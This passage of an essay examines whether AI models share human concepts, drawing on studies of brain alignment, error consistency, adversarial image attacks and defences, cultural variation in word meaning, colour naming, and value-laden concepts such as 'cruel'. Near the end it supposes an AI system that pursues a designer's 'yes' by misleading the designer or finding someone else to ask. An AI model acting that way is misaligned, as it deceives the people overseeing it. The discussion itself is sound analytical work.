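$$R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{reduced}},$$

where the reduced version includes only the sounds of speech. With all ten dimensions together, the models' ratings predicted the activity that speaker and listeners shared about as well as human ratings did.

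The models organised the dimensions differently from people. Animacy differed most from the human pattern when Hong and colleagues compared how each dimension related to the other nine. Emotion overlapped least with what the human ratings explained, and it came no closer in more capable models, although most other dimensions did. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn about emotion partly from their bodies and from other people, which text conveys only indirectly.

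The study used a single speaker and models that are now old. It also used the models' ratings of isolated words, so it doesn't show how the models represent those words internally. Still, it suggests that overall prediction is a weak test. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, finding that models matched people's judgements of sentences better than they matched the pattern of similarities among those judgements.

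A model's agreement with brains also depends on its training data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared people who spoke three different languages. For two models trained mainly on one language, agreement fell steeply as the listener's language became more distant from it. A third model, XLM-R, showed no such fall. Three languages are too few to settle much, but we would expect this result if the shared concepts are convergent and not natural.

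### Making the same mistakes

Two classifiers that are both right 90 per cent of the time may be wrong about completely different pictures. Comparing their mistakes shows more about where each draws its boundaries than comparing their successes does. The usual measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

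Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68 per cent. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

People make few mistakes with clear photographs, so researchers use distorted ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier comparisons had mixed distortions of very different difficulty. With blur and noise at similar settings in a program, one can leave a picture easy to recognise while the other ruins it. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how far each lowered people's accuracy, and left out pictures that people recognised no better than chance.

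Which models made the most human-like mistakes depended on how difficult the pictures were. With moderately difficult pictures, it was convolutional networks, an older design that builds up a picture from small patches, rather than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. With very difficult pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both images and text did well at every difficulty level, though Xu and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from the models' design and how much from their training.

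A second measure counts how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On moderately difficult pictures, several models came close to people on this measure, apparently because some details mislead people and models alike. Overall, though, no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. A model that matches people on clear photographs can therefore start to disagree with them as the photographs get worse, and its accuracy on the clear ones does little to predict this.

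### How concepts fit together

A model that is unsure whether a tree is an oak or a maple has at least recognised a tree. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test whether a model relates concepts to one another as people do. It starts from a graph, drawn up by experts in a subject, in which specific concepts belong to more general ones, and measures how much of the model's uncertainty the general concepts account for.

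Suppose a model gives a picture a 50 per cent chance of being an oak, 40 per cent of being a maple and 10 per cent of being a bus. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.36 bits. Grouping oak and maple under the human concept "tree", and counting the bus as a "vehicle", gives chances of 90 and 10 per cent and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. The grouping therefore removes about two thirds of the uncertainty. It would have removed much less if the 40 per cent had gone to "lorry" instead of "maple", even though the model's top answer would still have been "oak".

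In evaluations with experts, the method separated errors that otherwise looked alike. It also revealed ways the experts could improve their own graphs, so a mismatch can come from the graph rather than the model. The relations between concepts matter when someone has to build the intended concept from several entries in a list, as with "golden retriever".

### Agreement under pressure

All these tests use pictures and words that weren't chosen to make the model fail. Adversarial examples, such as the apple that an ordinary classifier labelled a toaster, are inputs altered to fool a model but not a person. In the usual test, the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

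Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute this to a gap between the rule people use to recognise things, which nobody can write down, and the rule a network learns from labelled pictures. An attacker searches for pictures on which the two rules differ. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also note that pictures altered to fool one network often fool networks with different designs, so models share errors that people are much less prone to make.

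They tried to narrow the gap by imitating human vision. A person's eyes keep moving and most of what they take in is blurred, so a person never sees an object as one fixed grid of pixels. Their classifier, which turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline around it, receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with added noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

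It also uses answers from its own intermediate layers. When an attack makes an ordinary network label a dog as a car, the middle layers often still indicate a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores so that no single layer can dominate, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each category, so an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

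Under a standard set of attacks, the classifier was still right about 72 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and about 48 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Both results were close to or better than the best then known, although the classifier had not been trained on adversarial examples, the usual remedy. Searches that started from an existing picture made recognisable changes, as with the cloud, and searches that started from nothing produced recognisable pictures of the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that classifiers that yield recognisable pictures in this way will also be hard to fool.

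### The defence re-examined

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the classifier was much easier to fool than it had seemed. Attacks usually work by following the slope of a classifier's scores towards a wrong answer. The random changes and the CrossMax rule had made that slope so jagged that standard attacks missed nearby pictures that would fool the classifier.

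Zhang and colleagues averaged the slope over many random runs. They also built their attacks against a simpler version that took the mean of the layers' answers, and then tried the resulting pictures on the full classifier. In their tests on 100 pictures from each dataset, accuracy looked like this:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
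| Strongest new attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are corrected figures. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation that had allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit.

Some of the successful alterations were still recognisable to people, including one that turned "sea" into "apple", but others were not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readable changes are not a reliable sign that a classifier is hard to fool. The multi-resolution classifier was probably closer to human vision in some respects, since it did produce recognisable pictures. But its boundary between classes, only a few steps of colour away from ordinary photographs, was still very different from ours.

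Part of the remaining gap may come from how models process fine visual detail. *MAME*, a study of which image changes people can perceive, found that people and models aligned well on high-level features but not on low-level ones. An attack can exploit any feature that affects the classifier's answer, whether or not people perceive it.

### Typical cases and the boundary

The evidence that people and models share everyday categories is strong. Vision models group dogs with other dogs about as reliably as people do, and language models sort familiar words into much the same groups as people do. People and models agree most on the typical members of these groups.

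The evidence on boundaries is much weaker, and most of it is discouraging. Muttenthaler and colleagues' Levels dataset of triplets includes a "class boundary" test, but it uses ordinary photographs from two categories, not cases that could belong to either. The dataset also records how long people took to choose, which is more useful evidence because people tend to be slow when a choice is close. Before fine-tuning, the models' uncertainty had almost no relation to people's response times on the triplets from three categories, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After fine-tuning, the correlations rose to about 0.5. The pretrained models were therefore often confident where people hesitate, though human judgements could teach them to do better.

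As before, how much a difference at the boundary matters depends on the new cases. Suppose that a model's concept of "poppy" matches the gardener's on every mature plant but is wrong about half the seedlings. In July, her second garden has 40 seedlings among its 1,000 plants, so the model misclassifies 20 plants, or 2 per cent, which is well within her tolerance of 5 per cent. In April, 600 of the plants are seedlings, so it misclassifies 300, or 30 per cent.

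An adversary does something similar on purpose by replacing ordinary cases with ones just beyond the boundary. A test on typical examples would miss the problem in either case, so the gardener would do better to ask about seedlings before she lets the model weed.

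## Concepts that differ between people and cultures

In the odd-one-out tests, people disagreed with one another as well as with models. If people use the same word for different concepts, "the human concept" refers to several concepts, and a list of candidates has to include the one the person meant.

The boundary of an idiosyncratic concept depends on a particular person, group or institution. "My kind of music" depends on the speaker, so two people can correctly use the phrase for very different songs. The boundary of "blue" depends on the language. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Institutions define tax residence and offside, and can change the definitions by a vote.

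### How many finches?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Someone assigned "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose which of the two was more similar to a finch. Participants answered every question twice, and their two answers matched 88 per cent of the time, so carelessness can't explain most of the differences between people.

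The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a method that doesn't fix the number of groups beforehand. Before it takes the answers into account, the method favours a small number of large groups. If it has already placed $n$ people, the prior probabilities for the next person are

$$P(\text{join a group of } x \text{ people}) = \frac{x}{n+1}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

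The hundredth person therefore has only a 1 per cent prior chance of starting a new group, and the method puts them in one only if their answers differ from everyone else's by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain. Even so, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, gave similar numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

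For coverage, it matters more how common each version is. Let $q_i$ be the share of people who hold version $i$. The chance that two random people share a version is $P = \sum_i q_i^2$, and it follows that the most common version has a share $q_{\max}$ with

$$P \le q_{\max} \le \sqrt{P}.$$

Marti and colleagues estimated $P$ at 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians. A list with only the most common version of each concept would suit at most 37 per cent of people for the animal with the lowest $P$, and at least 70 per cent for the animal with the highest.

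The paper also reports that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for one concept. The lower figure can't be the chance that two random people choose the same one of two options. If a share $p$ of people choose one option, that chance is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. So the groups are better evidence of variation than the agreement figures.

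People were also bad at noticing the variation. When asked how many people out of 100 would share their answer, they guessed about two thirds on average, almost regardless of the true number. They expected a majority to agree with them even on answers that hardly anyone else gave.

Wentworth's test for an unnatural concept is whether people who use the word keep confusing one another. The test can miss such concepts because people who assume that everyone agrees with them may use a word for years without discovering that they mean different things by it. Wentworth also told AXRP that social pressure pushes some words, particularly in politics, towards being bad abstractions. The larger spread for politicians is consistent with this, but concepts of animals varied too, and there is little social pressure on a concept like "finch".

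Wentworth has a better answer to the animal results. He argues that people can agree on what the average fish is like, and on the main ways fish vary, without agreeing on which animals count as fish. The study measured similarity and features, not boundaries. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still call exactly the same birds finches, so one entry on a list of concepts would work for both. But boundaries also vary. Marti and colleagues cite 1973 experiments in which William Labov found that people drew the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width, and disagreed most about atypical cases.

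### "Branch" and "aunt"

If the world supplied most of our concepts, words for ordinary physical things should mean much the same in every language. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan tested this on 1,010 meanings in 41 languages in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020). They trained word embeddings separately on each language's Wikipedia, giving each word a vector based on the words that appear near it.

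To compare a word with its translation, they took the word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language, translated them, and correlated the similarities in the two languages. They then repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations. In English, for instance, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51), but the French translations of those words have similarities to "beau" of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20.

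Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. English compared with itself averaged 0.53 when the two sets of vectors came from different collections of text. Words for concrete things aligned no better than words for abstract ones. Languages whose speakers had similar cultures aligned better, even after the researchers allowed for geography and shared ancestry.

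The meaning of "aunt" aligns better across languages than that of "branch", which we would not expect if physical structure were the main source of shared meaning. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to small, tightly organised systems. For example, a few dimensions, such as sex and generation, are enough to place most close relatives. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, but any language that adopts it has the same relation between five and ten.

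The scores measure how people use words, which can differ even when the words apply to the same things. The Danish word for 60, "tres", comes from an old way of counting in twenties. It applies to exactly the same groups of things as "sixty", yet Danish number words of this kind aligned slightly worse than other Danish number words. Low scores therefore don't prove that boundaries differ. Scores for individual words are also noisy. Across 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, they correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were, though the correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers averaged over whole subjects such as animals or the body.

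The finding about concrete words is in doubt too. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They agree with Thompson's team that meanings of both kinds differ more between languages that are more distant in geography and culture.

### Naming colours

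Colour is the best-studied case of variation between languages, and the variation is surprisingly orderly. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, along with similar data for American English.

They imagined a speaker who has a colour in mind and a listener who has to work out the colour from a single word. A language with few colour words is simple but vague, and one with many words is precise but complicated. An efficient language minimises

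$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y).$$

Here $M$ is the colour the speaker has in mind, slightly blurred because perception is imprecise, $W$ is the word, and $Y$ is the actual colour. The first term is the complexity of the naming system, in bits, and the second is its accuracy. The number $\beta$ sets the weight given to accuracy. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best system uses one word for everything. As $\beta$ grows, categories split in two at certain values, and in the limit every chip has its own name.

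For each real language, the researchers found the value of $\beta$ at which the language came closest to the best possible system, then compared the two sets of categories. The average difference was 0.18, where 0 means identical. An earlier theory, which measured complexity by counting colour words, gave 0.47. For both figures, the researchers tested languages they had left out when estimating how often people need to mention each colour, although they still fitted $\beta$ to each language. Differences in $\beta$ alone therefore account for most of the seemingly arbitrary variation between languages.

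### One structure and a few settings

Someone who expects learners to converge can use this result to answer the worry about variation. Perhaps people's versions of a concept share one structure and differ only slightly in its settings. A list could then hold that structure and let the user adjust it, instead of having a separate entry for every version. If there are $d$ settings with $r$ distinguishable values each, the one entry covers $r^d$ versions, but choosing among them takes only about $d \log_2 r$ yes-or-no answers. With one setting and a hundred values, as colour might have, that is about seven answers.

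HyRe already works roughly like this. Its 100 heads are the shared structure, and a new user's few labels set their weights. Some evidence suggests that the idea also extends beyond colour. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026) combines word embeddings from 53 languages with ratings by speakers of eight. It reports that word meanings lie along dimensions shared by all these languages, and that differences along those dimensions are associated with differences in climate.

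Artificial learners seem to find the structure in colour too. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game in which they had to communicate colours, with no human colour words to copy (*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*). The networks developed naming systems that balanced simplicity and accuracy much as human languages do. This balance depended on the networks using separate words instead of continuous signals, so the common constraint seems to come from communication rather than human biology.

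Language models show a similar tendency. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 a few colours labelled with made-up words and had them name all 330 chips. The first round's labels were random, and each later round used a sample of the previous round's answers as its examples, to imitate one generation teaching the next. Over the rounds, the naming systems became more efficient and more like those of real languages. Gemini's systems ended up covering the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while Llama's stayed at the simpler end. Both models had learned from a great deal of human writing about colour, and using made-up words doesn't remove that influence, so the earlier experiment with the game is cleaner evidence that the structure doesn't depend on copying people.

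Colour therefore strongly supports the reply, but it is an unusually favourable case. Everyone with normal colour vision starts from nearly the same space of colours, and a colour word only specifies where something lies in that space.

### The 122nd day

Tax residence shows how badly the reply can fit. A foreigner without a green card generally counts as resident in the United States for tax if they spend at least 31 days there this year and

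$$d_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}d_2 \ge 183,$$

where $d_0$ is the number of days this year, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers in the previous two years. Someone who spends 121 days there every year scores 181.5 and isn't resident. With one more day each year, the score is 183 and they are.

Britain also uses the number 183, but it counts only days in the current tax year. Someone who spends fewer days there may still be resident, depending on factors such as family, a home or work in the country. The British rule depends on different facts from the American one, so changing a number in one rule wouldn't produce the other. Efficiency limits how a language is likely to divide up colours, but a learner has no comparable principle for predicting tax rules.

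A rough match is also less useful here. A model with the concept "lives there for most of the year" would be right about nearly all tourists and lifelong inhabitants. But it would be wrong about someone who spends 122 days a year in America, and people in that position are likely to ask.

Coverage can still be excellent because governments publish their rules. A model can learn the rule from the text, or the user can paste in the current version. This works less well for categories that an institution never publishes, such as a bank's internal definition of a suspicious payment, and for rules that leave a lot to an official's judgement.

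Sometimes the boundary doesn't exist until somebody rules on a case. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. Any good list of candidate concepts would have included both the botanist's and the cook's, but a customs officer couldn't have worked out which to apply by learning more about tomatoes. The variation that Marti's team found also makes "ordinary meaning" a less definite standard than the court assumed.

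### Whose concept does a model have?

A model that learns from millions of people might represent all their versions of a concept, or only something like the average. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested ten small open models by using each to simulate a population, making its answers more random or telling it to answer as a person of a certain race, gender, age, home town and occupation.

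In one task, models simulating different people gave the colour they most associated with a word such as "tomato" or "optimism". Each simulated person answered twice, so the researchers could separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Human participants scored 15.8 on the measure of disagreement between people, and every model scored much lower. Adding irrelevant or scrambled text to the question increased the variety of answers more than describing a person did, which suggests that much of the extra variety was noise.

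The other task used the same questions about animals and politicians that Marti's team had asked people. A few models reached human levels of diversity, but most fell well short, and the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. In both tasks, models tuned on human or AI preferences tended to show less variety than similar models without that training.

These models had seven billion parameters and are now old. The test also measures only the answers a model gives, and a model that nearly always answers "oak" may still represent many other trees. The results suggest that simply asking a language model to list the meanings a label could have is risky, since it may repeat the most common one in different words. They are weaker evidence about what a probe or a sparse autoencoder could find.

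Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between languages in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*. They showed small open models 957 colours and asked for their names in ten languages. The models had 21 terms in common in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. French and English speakers' colour vocabularies don't differ that much, so the researchers attribute the gap to the training data. The counts depend on which models they included, because one model with weak French is enough to shorten the shared list.

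Even in English, the models did best on typical colours. They agreed with human names 83 to 100 per cent of the time on 111 of these, but on the full set of 330 chips they agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming only 64 to 83 per cent of the time. A model can therefore capture the general structure of colour and still put a particular language's boundaries between colours in the wrong places.

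### Learning one person's concept

If the right version isn't on the list, a person can try to build it with a few labels. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for images. The user names a concept, such as "healthy food", and a language model proposes narrower concepts to include or exclude, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food. The system then finds borderline pictures, perhaps of salads with creamy dressing, for the user to label. After each round, it rewrites the definition and keeps the version that best fits all the labels so far.

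Nine people each spent about 45 minutes defining one concept with this system and another by hand. The second concept was "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person then labelled 200 new pictures to test the result. The researchers scored the classifiers by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the pictures it selected that the person would also have selected, and $R$ is the share of the person's own selections that it found.

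For people who defined "healthy food" with the system, a classifier given only the name and a short description scored 0.48. It found 99 per cent of what they considered healthy, but they rejected two thirds of the pictures it selected. For people who defined the same concept by hand, the same kind of classifier scored 0.82 before they had refined anything. Each group had only a handful of people, but the gap shows that the model's default idea of healthy food was nearly right for some people and far too broad for others.

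With the system's help, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for the first group and from 0.48 to 0.59 for "paid to play". This is a real gain for less than an hour's work, but more than half of the pictures that the final "healthy food" classifiers selected were still wrong by their users' standards. The study can't show whether the written definitions left something out or the model misapplied good definitions. Scores were still generally rising when the sessions ended, so more time might have helped.

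*ReCoG* (2026) describes a newer method that needs only a few example images for each concept and no further training. It compares the candidates two at a time, using the features that distinguish that pair, because a feature that describes one of a user's products well may be useless for telling it from a similar one. This should help with selection, but the method was tested on bird species and computer-generated scenes, where a biologist or a program has already fixed the right answer. The tests therefore don't show whether it could learn someone's idea of healthy food.

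Wang and colleagues also question whether people start with a fixed concept in mind. They interviewed five professional content moderators, who typically started with a rough definition and refined it by searching for difficult cases. One participant in the main study, working by hand, said "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". Coverage presupposes that the intended concept exists before anyone asks a question. If borderline pictures help to create the concept, two sets of pictures could lead the same person to different concepts, and a list that covers one may not cover the other.

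The same person can also mean different things by a word depending on the topic. *Centroid analysis* (2026) cites a study of 500 Reddit users by Brendan Johns, which found differences in word meaning between users and between the same user's posts on different topics. A single setting for each person may therefore not be enough to capture what they mean.

### Where the text runs out

Versions of a concept that few people have written about are the hardest for a list to cover. Some may be built from a shared structure, as with a colour system. But someone whose private taste matches no common pattern may have to convey nearly all of it through labels.

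Many of the 110 languages in the colour survey have few speakers and little written text. A model could still come close to their colour categories by using one speaker's labels to adjust a single number. Nobody has shown that adjusting so few settings would be enough for their words for relatives, plants or illnesses.

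## Concepts that depend on values

Two people can agree on every physical fact about an event and still disagree about whether it was cruel. "Cruel" is a value-laden concept, which means that applying it correctly depends partly on what is good, bad or wanted. Many of the concepts that people most want a model to share, such as "harmful", "fair" and "offensive", are also value-laden.

Philosophers often call these concepts "thick", a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a thin concept such as "good" or "wrong" conveys an evaluation and little else, while a thick one such as "selfish" or "cruel" combines an evaluation with a description. Calling an act selfish means both that it is bad and that the person put their own interests ahead of someone else's. The gardener's word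 "weed" likewise describes a plant and conveys that someone wants it gone.

If we could always separate description from evaluation, value-laden concepts would pose no special problem for coverage. The list would need only the descriptive part, such as "puts one's own interests first", and the user could supply the disapproval. In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell questioned whether we can always separate the two.

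### What cruel acts have in common

Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. But a doctor who causes pain while drawing fluid from a patient's spine isn't being cruel. The philosopher Margaret Little used these examples to argue that we can't say what the cruel acts have in common, or why the doctor's act is different, without using the idea of cruelty.

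Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes both Little and Simon Kirchin. Kirchin describes how further facts can keep reversing a verdict. For example, refusing chocolate to a young child who desperately wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth, but sharing it anyway might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

McDowell imagines an outsider who meets a community with its own idea of some virtue or vice, such as cruelty. If "cruel" were just a neutral description plus an attitude of disapproval, the outsider could learn the description without understanding the disapproval, and would then know exactly which new acts the community would call cruel. McDowell doubts that anyone could do this, because the outsider has to understand the point of the concept to see which acts belong together. If he is right, no neutral description picks out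 all the cruel acts and nothing else, a claim philosophers call shapelessness.

McDowell doesn't deny that cruelty depends on the facts. According to a principle called supervenience, two acts that are alike in every other respect can't differ in cruelty. This guarantees that some rule links the facts to the verdicts, but the rule may be just an enormous list of cases. The list of every Boolean function of 20 features had the same weakness, since it covered any concept that depended on those features but didn't help select one. Such coverage is useful only if a much shorter rule will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides of the debate agree that an enormous list of cases and verdicts isn't a moral principle, because it would contain irrelevant details and explain nothing.

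### A pattern that nobody can state

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, point out that our moral verdicts depend heavily on the facts. We may call an act wrong because it breaks a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also note that we learn a moral concept from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They think we couldn't do this unless the examples shared a pattern.

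The pattern may be complicated. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains this with Wittgenstein's example of games. One game may share a feature with a second, and the second may share a different feature with a third, even if no feature is common to all games. Every game still has at least one feature from a list of such features, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern.

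Tsu defends shapelessness against them with several objections, including one from Jay Garfield that people can only learn a pattern if it is short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". The reply is that people may learn a pattern too complex for them to state. Tsu found this unsatisfying without an account of how they do it. Neural networks now make the reply more plausible, since an image classifier trained on a finite set of photographs can recognise new dogs, although nobody can write down the rule it uses. Our failure to state what cruel acts have in common is therefore only weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

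Another objection comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than they do a robin. Perhaps we learn what typical birds are like rather than what all birds share. But a model can measure how close something is to a typical example, so a list of concepts could still include this pattern.

The objection closest to McDowell's own view is that the pattern may lie in people's responses instead of in the acts. Tsu's example is an elderly man in a colourful costume who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, work out what they have in common, and still not know why they count as piety.

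A language model isn't much like this foreigner, because its training data include many people's explanations of what they find pious or cruel, and why. Even if cruel acts share no pattern of their own, the model may learn enough about people to predict which acts they will call cruel. A model trained only on silent videos of the same acts would be closer to McDowell's outsider.

Väyrynen doubts that any of this is unique to values. It is just as hard to say what painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain, though "painful" isn't an evaluative word. The same is true of some concepts in biology. He also found no direct argument for the strong version of shapelessness, which says that cruel acts share no neutral pattern, discoverable or not. The most he had seen anyone explicitly defend was that it may be true for all we know.

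Väyrynen's point makes the problem for coverage look more manageable. It may not be possible to build "cruel" from entries such as "causes pain" and "deliberate", but cruelty can have its own entry in the list, as pain can. The harder problem is whether that entry will match what a particular user means.

An analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a person's concept could fail to match any on a model's list. On their account, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good because it has certain properties, without specifying which. Two people could share this meaning and still disagree about nearly every case, because one thinks equality makes a distribution good and the other thinks rewarding effort does. The list could contain the shared part of the concept and leave a blank for the user's values. But filling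 the blank is much harder than setting the one number that distinguished most colour vocabularies, because a person's values may be as complicated as the concept itself.

### Boundaries that depend on what we want

Yudkowsky's *Unnatural Categories* (2008) calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what we value. Yudkowsky starts with "poison", which seems natural at first. We can't tell by looking that hemlock is poisonous and a carrot isn't, but we can find out what each does to a person who eats it.

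He then imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People would call only the second fatal, because they care much more about their brains than about one of their kidneys. Both poisons destroy an organ, and someone who only wanted to predict their effects would not need to classify them this way.

Experiments can't settle such cases on their own. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought a long legal battle over her life support. Even a scan showing how much of her brain remained couldn't establish whether ending life support would be murder unless people first agreed on which facts about the brain mattered.

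The problem arises even when the goal isn't noble. Suppose someone wants to fill the universe with paperclips and trains an AI system on examples, including near misses such as staples and gluesticks. The system classifies new objects correctly, so its designer lets it act. One of its options is to make paperclips the size of molecules. The designer never thought of these, but would have decided, after difficult deliberation, that they weren't real paperclips. If the paperclips were for office use, we could test whether they held paper together, but no such test exists when someone values paperclips for their own sake.

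One commenter on the post explained why this rarely causes problems in everyday speech. Two people may draw the boundary of a category slightly differently, but they never notice because nothing around them falls between the two boundaries. A goal is different because someone who pursues it may create cases that do fall between them. The distribution of new cases therefore depends partly on what the system does with the concept.

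The gardener could have this problem without any powerful AI system. The rule "self-sown and not a poppy" fits everything she has labelled so far. Then a wild orchid comes up in her lawn. Whether it is a weed depends on whether she wants it, and she may not know until she sees it flower. More information about orchids would help a model only if the model could also predict how she will feel about them.

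### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Someone who asks a model for the concept "cruel" could be asking for either of two things. The descriptive target is what people call cruel, and the normative target is what actually is cruel, by the standard that ought to settle new cases. For a group of people $G$, we can write the descriptive target as

$$d_G(x) = \Pr_{i \in G}\big[\text{person } i \text{ calls } x \text{ cruel}\big].$$

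The entry "most people in $G$ would call this cruel" covers the normative target only if the majority is right, by that standard, about nearly all the new cases.

A model can learn $d_G$ without having any standard of its own. People do something similar when they put a word in scare quotes. Someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual displays may refuse to call anything lewd, but can still predict what a disapproving neighbour would call lewd.

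Moral change shows how much the two targets can differ. Bear-baiting was popular entertainment in England for centuries before Britain banned it in 1835. A model trained only on writing from Shakespeare's time might correctly predict that most people at the time would not call it cruel. Nearly everyone today would say it was cruel all along. Väyrynen argues more generally that people can fully understand a word and still be wrong about what it applies to.

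Labels don't distinguish the two targets, because every label is somebody's verdict. Suppose a school wants software to flag cruel messages and asks its pupils to label examples. The school counsellor disagrees with the majority of pupils on 20 of 1,000 ordinary messages, or 2 per cent, which she can accept. The next term, a craze for faked recordings of classmates accounts for 150 of 1,000 messages. Most pupils think all 150 are funny rather than cruel, but the counsellor thinks 100 of them are cruel. If the old rate of disagreement holds for the other 850, software that still predicts the pupils' verdicts perfectly will be wrong by her standard on 117 messages, nearly 12 per cent.

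Sometimes people want the descriptive target. A broadcaster predicting how many viewers will complain about a film needs to know what they will find offensive, whether or not they are right, and a psychologist studying moral opinions needs the same kind of information. For these users, "cruel" is in principle no harder to identify than any other concept that varies between people.

A system could also ask a person which concept they meant. Yudkowsky considers making the designer's answer to "is this a paperclip?" the system's goal. His only reply is a hint that points to the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". The system could interpret each of these differently from the designer. If its goal is to get a "yes", it could, for example, mislead the designer or find someone else who fits its description of "me". Asking works better when the system only classifies cases and has no goal that a particular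 answer would serve, as when a gardener chooses a concept from a list.

### Harm and offence across cultures

The descriptive target also depends on the group, because people in different places disagree about what is harmful or offensive. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or personal taste, but most other participants, especially poorer ones, thought the acts were morally wrong. Their moral judgements depended more on how they felt about the acts than on whether they thought them harmful.

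A person from the second group who asks a model to list immoral acts may therefore be dissatisfied with "acts that harm someone", even if the model has an excellent concept of harm. The difference between the groups doesn't follow national borders, so a separate entry for each country wouldn't be enough.

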